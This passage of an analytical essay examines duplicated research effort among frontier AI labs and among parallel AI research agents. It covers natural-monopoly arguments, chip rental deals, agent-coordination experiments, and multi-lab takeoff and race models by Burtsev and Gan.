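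Broad categories like these can't measure repetition, because two labs that each spend 6% on safety could be running the same experiments or completely different ones. Measuring it would require comparing individual experiments. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data. If a rival gave the same evaluators similar access, they could take a random sample of experiments from each lab, check how many had a close match at the other, and publish only the percentage.

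### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Some economists and lawyers worry that repeated spending will eventually leave room for only one AI company. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. Railways are the usual example, because a second track between the same two towns costs about as much as the first.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argued that training an AI model is expensive but using it is cheap, so every new competitor has to pay the large fixed cost of training again. Spending on computing power for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year, and they concluded that a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer labs, which they called "a growing force towards natural monopoly".

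They also noted that the market was growing, and they didn't know whether it or the cost of research and training would grow faster. Suppose each lab must spend F on research and training, and the labs' combined revenue exceeds the cost of serving customers by M. The market can then support at most M/F labs. That limit rises if M grows faster than F and falls if F grows faster. If F triples while M doubles, for example, the limit falls from nine labs to six.

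*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a reply to this and similar arguments in the *Minnesota Law Review*, compares the fixed cost of training a model with the size of the market. It uses rough figures for OpenAI of $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to serve its users and more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, one company could serve everyone for $6 billion, and two companies sharing the same customers would together spend $7 billion, only 17% more.

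But the $1 billion covers only the training run. Korinek and Vipra note that estimates of training costs usually leave out trial runs. If the final run is a tenth of research spending, as it was at OpenAI in 2024, developing the model costs $10 billion. One company would then spend $15 billion, and two would together spend $25 billion, or 67% more. If the two shared their experiments and repeated only the final run, they would together spend $16 billion. Most of the extra spending therefore goes to experiments, which the second company might not need to repeat.

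Anthropic's accounts suggest that the market has recently grown faster than computing costs. In 2025 the company spent about $1.50 on computing power for every dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026 it spent about 55 cents, with revenue of $16.3 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The ratio rose slightly in the third quarter, to a little under 60 cents. One fast-growing company can't represent the whole industry, and some of its growth may have come at its rivals' expense, but these figures don't suggest that the market is close to its limit.

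Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers can catch up cheaply, citing an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a rival would pay about 35% of the leader's cost to train an equally good model one year later, and about 12.5% two years later. They accept that some of this spending is wasted, but argue that the waste soon becomes small. Their example is GPT-4, which cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. Less than two years later, DeepSeek trained V3, a better model, for just over $5 million, though that figure excludes the research that made it possible.

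This argument applies to followers but not to labs that train similar models at the same time. Two labs at the frontier in the same month face the same costs, and neither can wait for prices to fall without losing its position. Labs like these account for most of the computing power in the upper bound.

Goldstein and Salib rely on a different argument for the frontier labs, that competition produces enough innovation to outweigh the repeated spending. They think society should let many companies make large bets, knowing that most will fail, because experts disagree about how to improve AI. If a government allowed only one company and regulated it like an electric utility, officials would have to decide which improvements were worth pursuing. Goldstein and Salib say the innovations "certainly outweigh" the present waste, but they don't measure either one. Their argument is also weaker if the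 companies make the same bets, as Dasgupta and Maskin's model of competing firms predicts.

Korinek and Vipra suggest reducing the repetition, while keeping several companies in the market, by requiring labs to disclose how they design their models and by supporting open-source development. This would make it easier for new companies to catch up, but Korinek and Vipra warn that sharing the most capable models could be dangerous.

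### What society gets from parallel runs

Rival labs can choose different data, designs and training methods, so their models end up with different strengths. Goldstein and Salib give the example of one model better at mathematics and another better at writing code. Many customers would pay for both, so a second model can be useful even if it is no better overall. Training it also tests whether a different method works at full scale, although other labs learn little if the details stay secret.

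Parallel runs also insure against failure. Suppose each final run has an independent 20% chance of failing, and if all of them fail, another attempt succeeds six months later. The expected delay is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months with one lab, 0.24 months with two, and 0.05 months with three. The second run therefore saves about a month on average, and the third about six days. If each run costs $1 billion, the insurance alone justifies the second run when a month's delay would cost society more than about $1 billion, and the third when it would cost more than about $5 billion.

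A second lab's training run is less useful as a backup if both labs use the same method, as with any parallel projects, or if scaling tests are reliable. If testing reduces the chance of failure from 20% to 5%, the second run saves only about nine days on average.

Customers also get lower prices. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of generating text with its GPT-4 models by 92% in less than 18 months. OpenAI also released an update within a week of losing first place to Google on a popular ranking. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

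That was equal to about 3.5% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Some of it might have happened without competition, because models also became cheaper to run. For customers who would have bought the service anyway, a lower price only moves money from the company to them. Society gains when lower prices lead people to use AI for things that weren't worth paying for at the old price.

### Renting chips to rivals

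A lab that has more chips than it needs can rent them to a competitor. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google.

These deals mean that a lab that falls behind doesn't have to waste its hardware. In many race models, a firm that loses can't recover its up-front costs, but chips are just as useful for someone else's research. Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30% that year, and Nolan notes that Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term computing power than for long-term contracts. A lab that repeats a rival's experiment may therefore be keeping another lab from trying something new.

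Renting doesn't necessarily reduce repetition, though. Moving 300,000 units from SpaceXAI to Anthropic leaves the upper bound at 72%, because OpenAI is still the largest lab and the total hasn't changed. Repetition would fall if SpaceXAI stopped doing research that other labs also do. But SpaceX plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. If SpaceX keeps its own research program, it will still have to work out the basic methods that its rivals keep secret, since renting chips to Anthropic doesn't give either company the results of the other's experiments.

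## Automated researchers and the limits of parallel work, 2025 to 2026

AI labs increasingly use their chips to run AI agents that propose, program and carry out experiments. Labs will repeat less work if these agents coordinate better than people do, but more if the agents keep having the same few ideas. In experiments from 2026, agents that chose their own tasks sometimes all picked the same one. A coordinator that handed out different tasks prevented some of this and used less than 1% of the tokens. But these experiments involved at most 15 agents, and takeoff models assume far more.

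### Why copies might waste less effort

Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with the same weights and background information as an existing one, and copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. One of the five lab researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) also thought a company of AI workers might coordinate better, partly because many would share the same weights.

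In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that 100 times as much research effort over a year would speed up research by a factor of about 30. That implies a λ of 0.74, and they use 0.75 in their model. They argue that λ could be closer to 1 for AI, because Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent crowding among human researchers to falling ability, and copies of a model are all equally able. If half the gap between 0.75 and 1 disappeared, λ would be 0.875 and the same increase in effort would speed up research by a factor of 56.

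This is a good reason to expect a higher λ, but it has nothing to do with duplication, because two equally able copies can still run the same experiment.

Other limits could outweigh any gain from better coordination. Forethought asked the five researchers about a scenario Davidson and Houlden also used, in which 30 fast-thinking copies replace each employee. Cognitive labor rises 900-fold, but the researchers guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast. Fitting a single exponent to those guesses gives a value between 0.10 and 0.44. Most blamed the wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, which would slow progress even if no two copies ever had the same idea.

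### How similar AI-generated ideas are

Copies of one model approach problems in the same way, which Trammell considers a severe limitation today. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, report that separate sessions with a language model tend to produce less varied ideas than separate people do. The survey *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes a similar result for essays. Each additional essay adds less variety as a collection grows, and the decline is faster when a model writes the essays than when people do. If research ideas follow the same pattern, adding copies of a model will bring diminishing returns sooner than adding people.

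Product ideas and essays are only loosely related to AI research. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) is more relevant, because it gave models small groups of related papers and classified the research ideas they proposed. The models' ideas covered a much narrower range of types than human researchers' ideas, and tended to combine existing work. The pattern was about the same across scientific fields and model families.

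That last result suggests that rival labs' research would not become very different if they used different models. *IDEAFix* (2026) also found that models from different providers gave similar answers to creative tasks, with a strong preference for digital technology. But two models can propose the same type of idea without repeating each other's work. For example, one might combine two training methods while the other combines two ways of filtering data. These studies therefore show that models favor the same kinds of research, but they don't measure how likely two models are to run the same experiment.

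Some of the missing variety may also have little value. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on human preferences can do better than untuned models when the quality of the ideas is considered, although many researchers blame this training for repetitive output.

A simple example shows how much a shared preference could cost. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas worth testing and 100 agents each choose one without consulting the others:

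- If every idea is equally likely to be chosen, the agents test about 95 different ideas.
- If half of all choices go to the same ten favorites, they test about 59.
- If the agents share a list and cross off each idea as someone takes it, they test 100, whatever their preferences.

Coordination can therefore prevent repetition even among agents that think alike, but it can't produce ideas that none of them would have. A narrow range of ideas could thus slow progress even without duplication. Trammell thinks developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones, since models are easier to modify than brains.

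### A ceiling on useful effort

Trammell argued in July 2026 that λ can't be constant, because a constant λ implies that more effort always helps, no matter how many researchers are already at work. He imagines a project to make a factory's robots more cheaply. However many of today's engineers joined, they couldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process several times.

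He therefore adds a second input, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes anything that helps researchers divide up work, carry it out at the same time and combine the results. A good simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. So would software that coordinates teams of AI agents. The scarcer input sets the limit:

useful effort = min(raw effort, effort that parallelization technology can absorb)

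If a lab can make use of only 10,000 researchers at once but runs a million copies of an automated researcher, at least 99% of the copies' effort adds nothing. Some copies will repeat each other's work and others will have nothing useful to do. Beyond 10,000, adding copies doesn't speed up research (λ is zero) until better tools raise that limit.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a milder alternative in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and credit the point to Trammell. In their version, progress rises with the logarithm of effort, so there is no ceiling but each tenfold increase adds only a fixed amount. They chose the units so that λ would be 0.75 at today's level of effort. The table compares the three assumptions, with the difficulty of further progress held fixed and an arbitrary ceiling at 100 times today's effort:

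| Research effort, relative to today | Speed with λ = 0.75 | Speed with logarithmic returns | Speed with a ceiling at 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 5.6 times | 2.7 times | 5.6 times |
| 100 times | 32 times | 4.5 times | 32 times |
| 10,000 times | 1,000 times | 7.9 times | 32 times |
| 10 million times | 178,000 times | 13 times | 32 times |

The last row matters most to MacAskill and Moorhouse because, even in their conservative scenario, they expect research effort to grow about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. With a constant λ, this growth would easily produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They concede that this is not clear with logarithmic returns, especially once they account for ideas getting harder to find.

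Historical data can't easily settle which column is right. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, in which case growth would have looked the same with or without a ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes the related argument that the standard equation is likely to mislead forecasters who apply it far outside the conditions in which economists estimated it.

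### Two bottlenecks and three outcomes

Trammell argues that AI research can't be split up without limit, partly because experiments have serial depth, meaning that later steps in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one.

The other bottleneck is coordination, which includes avoiding duplicated work. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, spread out across promising directions and combine what they find. Sharing code and logs may greatly raise the limit on coordination when AI replaces human researchers, but Trammell expects this to be a single large jump. After that, progress could depend on how quickly researchers improve the tools for working together, which is a research problem with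 the same limits.

Trammell describes three possible outcomes once AI does the research:

- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The ceiling doesn't matter, and the standard models are right.
- It improves more slowly than effort grows but faster than the technological frontier advances. Progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

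The research production function gives a rough idea of how small the differences between these cases are. Suppose r is 1.2, which is Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, and each 1% improvement in algorithms adds 1% to the number of AI researchers. If the ceiling is the tighter limit, the relevant r is 1.2 times the percentage by which the ceiling rises:

| Rise in the ceiling for each 1% improvement in algorithms | Effective r | Result |
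| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% or more | 1.2 | progress accelerates as in the standard models |
| 0.9% | 1.08 | progress accelerates more slowly |
| 0.83% | 1.0 | growth is steady |
| 0.5% | 0.6 | growth slows down |

Trammell's three cases do not include the outcome in the last row. In this example, coordination tools that lag 17% behind algorithms are enough to prevent an explosion. A lab might not notice the problem at first, because the ceiling has no effect until the number of AI researchers reaches it.

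Trammell claims that forecasters need an estimate of how fast the ceiling rises and don't have one. He doesn't conclude that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion. Better research taste, for example, could speed up progress without more copies.

### Experiments with more and more agents

The most informative experiment so far held the total amount of AI work fixed and varied how many agents shared it. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an Advisor agent reads a summary of all results and assigns each Worker agent a specific experiment. They gave teams of 1, 3, 7 and 15 Workers the same problems. One was to make a small program called a kernel run in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated chip. Four others, from a test called FrontierSWE, were large programming jobs such as rewriting software in another language. Each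 team could use 1 billion tokens on the kernel and 700 million on each programming job.

| Workers | Kernel's running time (cycles) | Hours taken | Average score on the four programming jobs | Average hours taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,109 | 98 | 41 | 62 |
| 3 | 1,112 | 39 | 50 | 23 |
| 7 | 1,113 | 18 | 44 | 14 |
| 15 | 1,107 | 15 | 46 | 9 |

On the kernel, 15 Workers got almost exactly the same result as one Worker with the same total number of tokens. They finished only 6.6 times as fast, which is equivalent to a λ of 0.70, close to the values that takeoff modelers use. Repeated work can't be the main reason the speedup was less than 15-fold, because the Workers should then have needed more tokens to get the same result. They probably spent some of the time waiting for each other or for test results.

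This number is not very reliable. Almost every entry in the table comes from a single run. A different model got the running time down to 1,039 cycles, so the four kernel results may be alike because every team had reached its model's limit. After using a quarter of the tokens, the teams of 7 and 15 were well behind the single Worker. On the programming jobs, the best team size varied by task.

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, compared one agent with four agents that couldn't see each other's work, again with the same total spending. Averaged over three runs, the four agents did 21% better on a programming contest problem, 10% better on an algorithm design problem and 14% better on the kernel. They did no better than the one agent on a fourth task, nanochat, in which agents edit a program that trains a small language model for five minutes.

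Together, the four nanochat agents matched a single agent that had four times as much money as each of them, so it would be wrong to call three of them redundant. They could also have finished sooner because they worked at the same time.

The more serious waste in this experiment occurred within each agent's own work. As their records of past attempts grew, the agents made smaller changes and reasoned less. On the kernel task, about 70% of the single agents' turns produced no new version of the program, and these turns used two thirds of the money. Progress resumed when Tan and colleagues erased everything except the best program so far and restarted from it. On the contest problem, a team of four that had stopped improving gained 9.2% after a fresh start, compared with 1.4% without one, and the fresh start cost less.

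*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) found that independent runs on research and engineering tasks often stalled at very different scores. Copies of one model can therefore follow different paths, even if they tend to produce similar ideas.

### How agents repeat each other's work

None of these experiments measured what share of all work was repeated, but Zhang and colleagues give detailed examples. In one, several agents were rewriting libexpat, a program that reads XML files. They used a system called CORAL, in which agents share notes and results but choose their own tasks. Two of the agents started from the same version and added the same check, two minutes apart. Their code was nearly identical and got the same score. One of them then posted a note claiming the next task, but the other had last read the notes before the claim appeared and did the same task.

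Within 13 minutes, the two agents had built two features twice. CORAL recorded both copies as improvements because it compared each one with its agent's starting version rather than the best version so far. A lab that counted successful experiments this way would overestimate its progress.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their own system without giving the Workers the Advisor's assignments. In one round, the Advisor had proposed three different tasks, but the three Workers, who hadn't received them, all added the same feature to the same code, and none improved the score. In both of the other runs, all three Workers also chose the same feature as each other.

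Over a further 100 million tokens, teams without assignments made 11% to 46% less progress on the kernel and 53% to 84% less on libexpat. These figures overstate the effect of duplication, because the Workers also lost the Advisor's judgment about which tasks were promising. Even so, the assignments were good value, since the Advisor used only about 0.2% to 0.5% of all tokens, or 1% to 2% of the cost.

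Sharing everything worked less well than assigning tasks. When Zhang and colleagues let every Worker read the full record and all the other Workers' programs, progress fell in every comparison. In the one full-length run with full sharing, the final kernel took 1,336 cycles instead of about 1,112. This weakens the argument that copies will coordinate well because they can share everything. Sharing prevents some accidental repetition but can also distract agents or draw them toward the same approach.

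*AReaL-RSI* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its agents shared what they had learned and had specialized roles, and their kernels ran 2% to 28% faster than those of independent agents and 1% to 34% faster than those of agents that only shared. Sharing without roles must have done worse than no sharing on at least one task, because the lead over agents that only shared reached 34%, while the lead over independent agents never exceeded 28%.

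Dividing agents by subject may sometimes be enough to avoid duplication. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents working on nanochat formed three teams, for the model's architecture, its training schedule and its optimizer (the rule for updating its weights). They made seven improvements, each in a different direction. Real research is harder to divide this neatly. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on problems from AI papers, found that they often kept patching the first approach that ran instead of trying others, and were poor at managing several experiments at once.

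### A proposed test on NanoGPT

Trammell proposes measuring the limits of parallel work directly. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and measure each group's progress. They could then find the point at which additional agents mostly duplicated work or got in each other's way, and test how far better coordination tools moved that point. Studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues instead held total spending fixed, so their larger teams had no more resources than their smaller ones.

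Trammell suggests using NanoGPT, a small language model. In the existing NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train it to a set level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. According to METR (2026), AI agents had earned credit for four recent contributions by April 2026. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labor, which gives a standard for judging the agents.

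The main difficulty is distinguishing losses caused by parallel work from slowdowns caused by the problem getting harder. A larger group makes more progress in a week, so it faces harder problems by the end of it. One way to separate the two effects is to compare how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same point. If 10 agents need seven days to make training 4% faster and 100 agents need two days, the larger group is 3.5 times as fast and λ is 0.54. Researchers could then use the agents' logs to measure how much of the loss came from repeated experiments and how much from waiting.

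Researchers could adapt the same experiment to measure duplication between labs. They could divide 100 agents into five groups of 20 that can't see each other's results, and compare them with 100 agents that share an advisor. They could then give each group a different company's model to test whether rival models choose different experiments.

### Inside a lab and between labs

Most research on teams of AI agents assumes that one organization controls all the agents, so it is of little use for understanding rivalry. Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026) make this criticism in *MACC* and warn that large numbers of AI agents could add to the repetition that secrecy already causes among scientists. They propose a shared workspace that records every agent's models, settings and results, and rewards agents for sharing reproducible work. Frontier labs would have to reveal valuable secrets to take part,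 so they are unlikely to join voluntarily.

An advisor inside one lab can't stop that lab's agents from repeating a rival's experiments if it doesn't know about them. In the earlier example of five labs that do the work of three, half of each additional lab's work overlaps with the others' and u is 60%. If each lab also repeats half of its own agents' work, u falls to 30%. Perfect coordination inside every lab would bring u back to only 60%. If the labs' models also produced such similar ideas that the overlap between labs rose from half to three quarters, the same coordination would bring u to only 40%.

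The overlap might not rise that much. *Academia x Industry* notes that several groups may use AI agents to improve the same kind of program but give them different skills, strategies and prompts, so the groups' technical approaches are unlikely to be identical, at least in the near term. Labs also have different chips and private data.

Faster research could increase the overlap even if the labs' ideas stay as varied as they are now. Suppose a lab keeps a new method secret for eight months, and a rival begins a year-long search for it on the day of the discovery. The rival completes two thirds of the search before it learns of the method and can stop. If AI makes the search ten times as fast, the rival finishes in about five weeks and duplicates the whole search. To keep the overlap at two thirds, the first lab would have to reveal its method after about three and a half weeks.

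Labs would also learn less from each other's former employees. Trammell counts it as an advantage that AI models presumably won't leave a lab to found a competitor. But if AI agents did most of the research, fewer people would know enough about it to pass it on when they changed jobs.

However, duplication inside labs could matter more for forecasts of a rapid takeoff. Duplication between five equal labs can't push the useful fraction of research, u, below 20%, but duplication inside a single lab has no such minimum. If a lab's tools can coordinate only 10,000 copies of an automated researcher, the useful fraction falls to 10% when the lab runs 100,000 copies and to 1% when it runs a million.

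## Models with several labs, 2026

Two models from 2026 drop the assumption of a single developer. In Mikhail Burtsev's model, labs speed each other up, and together they can reach a self-sustaining acceleration that none could reach alone. In Li Gan's model, labs learn nothing from each other unless they publish, and competition makes them finish the last stretch of AI development almost four times as fast as they would under a common rule. Neither model accounts for overlap between the labs' research. Adding overlap to Gan's model can reverse the effect of partial openness.

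### Feedback within and between labs

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, starts with one lab whose AI helps with its own research. An improvement speeds up later research because better AI is better at research, but it also slows it down because the easier ideas are gone. Burtsev compares the two effects:

R = g / σ

Here g is how much a small improvement raises the speed of later research, after losses such as results that never make it into the next model. σ is how much the same improvement lowers that speed by making further progress harder. Burtsev calls R a reproduction number, the epidemiologists' term for how many people each patient infects. At R = 0.7, an improvement leads to another 0.7 times as large, then to one 0.49 times as large, and the effect dies out. Above 1, the effect grows. This threshold is closely related to the usual test in takeoff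 models, which is whether r = λ/β exceeds 1. In his basic model, extra research effort speeds everything up but doesn't change R.

With several labs, he replaces R with a matrix that has one row and one column for each lab. The entry in row i and column j is the effect of lab j's improvements on lab i's research, divided by how quickly lab i's research gets harder. The diagonal entries are each lab's feedback on itself, and the rest are transfers between labs. Improvements feed on themselves if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which an improvement's effect eventually grows each round, once it has spread among the labs.

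Take two labs that each have a feedback of 0.7 on themselves and a transfer of 0.4 from the other. The largest eigenvalue is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. The table follows an improvement of size 1 that starts in lab A:

| Round | Lab A | Lab B | Both labs | Lab A with no transfers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.34 |

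Neither lab passes 1 on its own, but the total grows by 10% a round. A forecaster who studied only one of the labs would conclude that self-sustaining acceleration was impossible.

Transfers have to run in both directions for this to work. For two labs with the same feedback on themselves, the largest eigenvalue is

own feedback + √(transfer from A to B × transfer from B to A)

If B learns from A but A learns nothing from B, the second term is zero and the result is 0.7. A leader whose rivals only copy it therefore gets no help from them in reaching the threshold, however fast they copy. With transfers of 0.4 one way and 0.1 the other, the result is 0.9.

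Duplication would lower the transfers, because a lab gains nothing from hearing about a method it has already found. If each lab already knew half of what it could learn from the other, both transfers would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and the eigenvalue would fall from 1.1 to 0.9. In this example, an overlap of 25% is enough to lower the eigenvalue to 1. So overlap can decide whether progress accelerates if the labs are close to the threshold and depend on each other to cross it.

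Even with transfers, the labs in Burtsev's equations don't share a stock of discoveries. Research gets harder for a lab only as its own capability rises. A rival's progress speeds up the lab's research, but the lab still has to do all the same work itself, like a follower rebuilding a known result with some hints.

An R above 1 also doesn't guarantee a dramatic takeoff. However much research effort the labs add, an improvement's effect can't grow faster than ln(R)/τ a year, where τ is the delay in years before an improvement speeds up later research. With R = 1.1, the limit is 19% a year if the delay is half a year and under 10% if it is a full year.

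### Open labs and competing blocs

Burtsev simulates three ways of organizing AI research. He measures capability on a scale from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of current research methods. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI competent across a broad range of tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8.

| Scenario | Research effort, relative to baseline | Delay before an improvement speeds up research | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
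| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed labs | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open labs | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Competing blocs | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.4 |

The competing blocs reach AGI first because they put in the most effort, but the open labs reach superintelligence about ten months before the blocs do, with over a third less total research effort. At the start, none of the open labs could sustain an acceleration alone, so they depend on what they learn from each other. Effort only multiplies speed in this model, so if the open labs put in as much effort as the blocs, they would reach AGI in a little over 6.5 years.

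This comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to openness, because the blocs also have twice the delay. Burtsev chose the longer delay to represent slow copying between rivals. The known gaps between labs for speculative decoding and reasoning models were two to four months, which is closer to the delays in his other two scenarios.

The closed labs are hard to compare with a single developer for a similar reason. They reach AGI 2.5 years sooner than the single lab in the simulation on which Burtsev based all three scenarios. But the leading closed lab starts with higher feedback on itself than the single lab (1.00 versus 0.75), and its improvements take effect sooner.

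Burtsev calls all the scenario settings illustrative. He set the overall pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 if AI gave no help with research, roughly in line with expert surveys. He chose the strength of the feedback, the transfers and the rate at which research gets harder without direct estimates of any of them. The years in the table are therefore useful for comparing mechanisms but shouldn't be read as forecasts. He lists the transfer of improvements between organizations among the quantities that researchers should try to measure.

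### Three labs that each do all the work

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The main version of the model has no transfers. The labs finish the period in 18 months if they race, and in 69 months if a common rule sets the same research share for all of them to maximize their joint payoff.

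Each lab advances its own frontier using its own computing power, and a discovery in one lab doesn't help the others. Three labs that each put half their computing power into research take 18 months, the same as one such lab would take alone. The other two only repeat its work, so the useful fraction u is a third. The common rule slows all three labs without reducing this duplication.

The labs race for two reasons. First, a catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three, so a lab that speeds up bears only a third of the expected losses it causes. Second, arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize at its rivals' expense, as in Loury's model of patent races.

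Gan measures the result by how much safer a month of delay must make development before a lab will accept it. He adds up the monthly risks of catastrophe to get what he calls the cumulative hazard. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it lowers this sum by 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate. A racing lab has a much higher threshold:

3 × 0.25 + 7.5 ≈ 8.3 percentage points

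The factor of 3 comes from the shared danger and the 7.5 from the contest for the prize. Racing labs therefore spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, while the common rule would allow 0.06%. The slower period is still less than four times as long, because the labs' computing power doubles every six months and even 0.06% of it eventually becomes a large amount.

Competition speeds up the frontier in this model even though the rivals add no knowledge. With two labs instead of three, the period would last about 28 months, and with four it would last less than 15. Each lab works faster when it has more rivals to take the prize from.

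The 18 months is one of Gan's inputs. His results are the 69 months and the explanation of why labs would race that hard. The main inputs are:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | a forecasting group's judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | the same group's judgment |
| Racing labs' research share | 50% | assumed |
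| Effect of four times the computing power | research goes twice as fast | assumed |
| Growth of computing power | doubles every 6 months | assumed |
| Effect of a one-year lead | multiplies the odds against a rival by 2.5 | fitted so that labs choose a 50% share |

The judgments come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The easiest input to check, the growth of computing power, is close to Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity doubles every seven months. Nobody has measured the other inputs.

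The 69-month figure depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance were 25% instead of 75%, the common rule would allow 0.72% of computing power for research, and Gan's formula would give a period of about 48 months.

### Whether open publication would slow the race

Gan finds that open publication would slow the labs to the same pace as the common rule. In its ideal form, every lab publishes its findings immediately and all work from one shared frontier, so no lab can get ahead and speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. One lab's research moves the shared frontier only a third as far as the same research by all three would. The lab therefore gets a third of the time saved and adds a third of the danger, and it weighs the two as the common rule would.

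In Gan's equations, pooling research does not speed up progress, even though it should end duplication. The speed of the shared frontier depends on the average of the labs' research shares, so three labs that publish everything and spend 50% on research still take 18 months, the same as one lab alone. The whole slowdown therefore comes from incentives.

His formula can be used to see what happens if pooling does help. Suppose the three labs keep spending 50% but publish everything, and d is the share of each additional lab's work that still overlaps with the others':

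| Remaining overlap (d) | Labs' worth of distinct research | Length of the takeoff period | Research share that would keep it at 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (Gan's assumption) | 1 | 18 months | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 14.4 months | 25% |
| None | 3 | 12.5 months | 16.7% |

If publication ended all overlap, the labs would have to cut their research shares by two thirds just to offset the gain in efficiency.

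Under ideal openness, labs would cut their research spending by far more, so Gan's conclusion still holds. In his model, labs care about how fast the frontier moves, not how much research it takes. If pooling tripled the effect of their research, each would spend about 0.02% instead of 0.06%, and the period would still last 69 months, as long as safety knowledge accumulated at the same rate.

Gan notes that openness is partial in practice, since labs publish with a lag and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. The lag and the private research give labs a reason to race again. If enough competition remains that labs cut research only from 50% to 30%, the takeoff period lengthens from 18 to 21 months under Gan's averaging. If the published results are still complete enough to end all overlap, it shortens instead to about 15 months.

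Greater openness could speed up AI progress or slow it down, depending on how much of each other's work labs currently repeat and how strongly they respond to losing their lead. Labs become more efficient as soon as they can use each other's results, but the slowdown occurs only if most of the advantage of being first disappears. Imperfect openness therefore seems more likely to speed up progress, unless labs repeat very little of each other's work today.

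### The same resources split among more firms

In Gan's model, each added lab brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead examines what happens when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays arrival.

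In one model of several firms competing to build AGI, dividing the industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which raises both total speed and the risk of disaster once someone succeeds. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

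Duplication could reverse the effect of fragmentation on speed. Suppose a single firm with 100 units of resources spends 60 on speed, while three firms that split the same 100 units equally spend 80 in total. If the three firms' work doesn't overlap, useful effort rises from 60 to 80. If it overlaps completely, only one firm's 26.7 units count, and progress is slower than with a single firm. The break-even point is an overlap of about 38%.

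Fragmentation could then delay AGI and still make it more dangerous. In the example, safety spending falls from 40 units to 20. If the firms also repeated each other's safety research, as few as 6.7 of those 20 units would be distinct. A government deciding whether to allow AI labs to merge would therefore need to know the overlap in both kinds of research, but none of these models provides an estimate.

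### Anthropic's six-week delay

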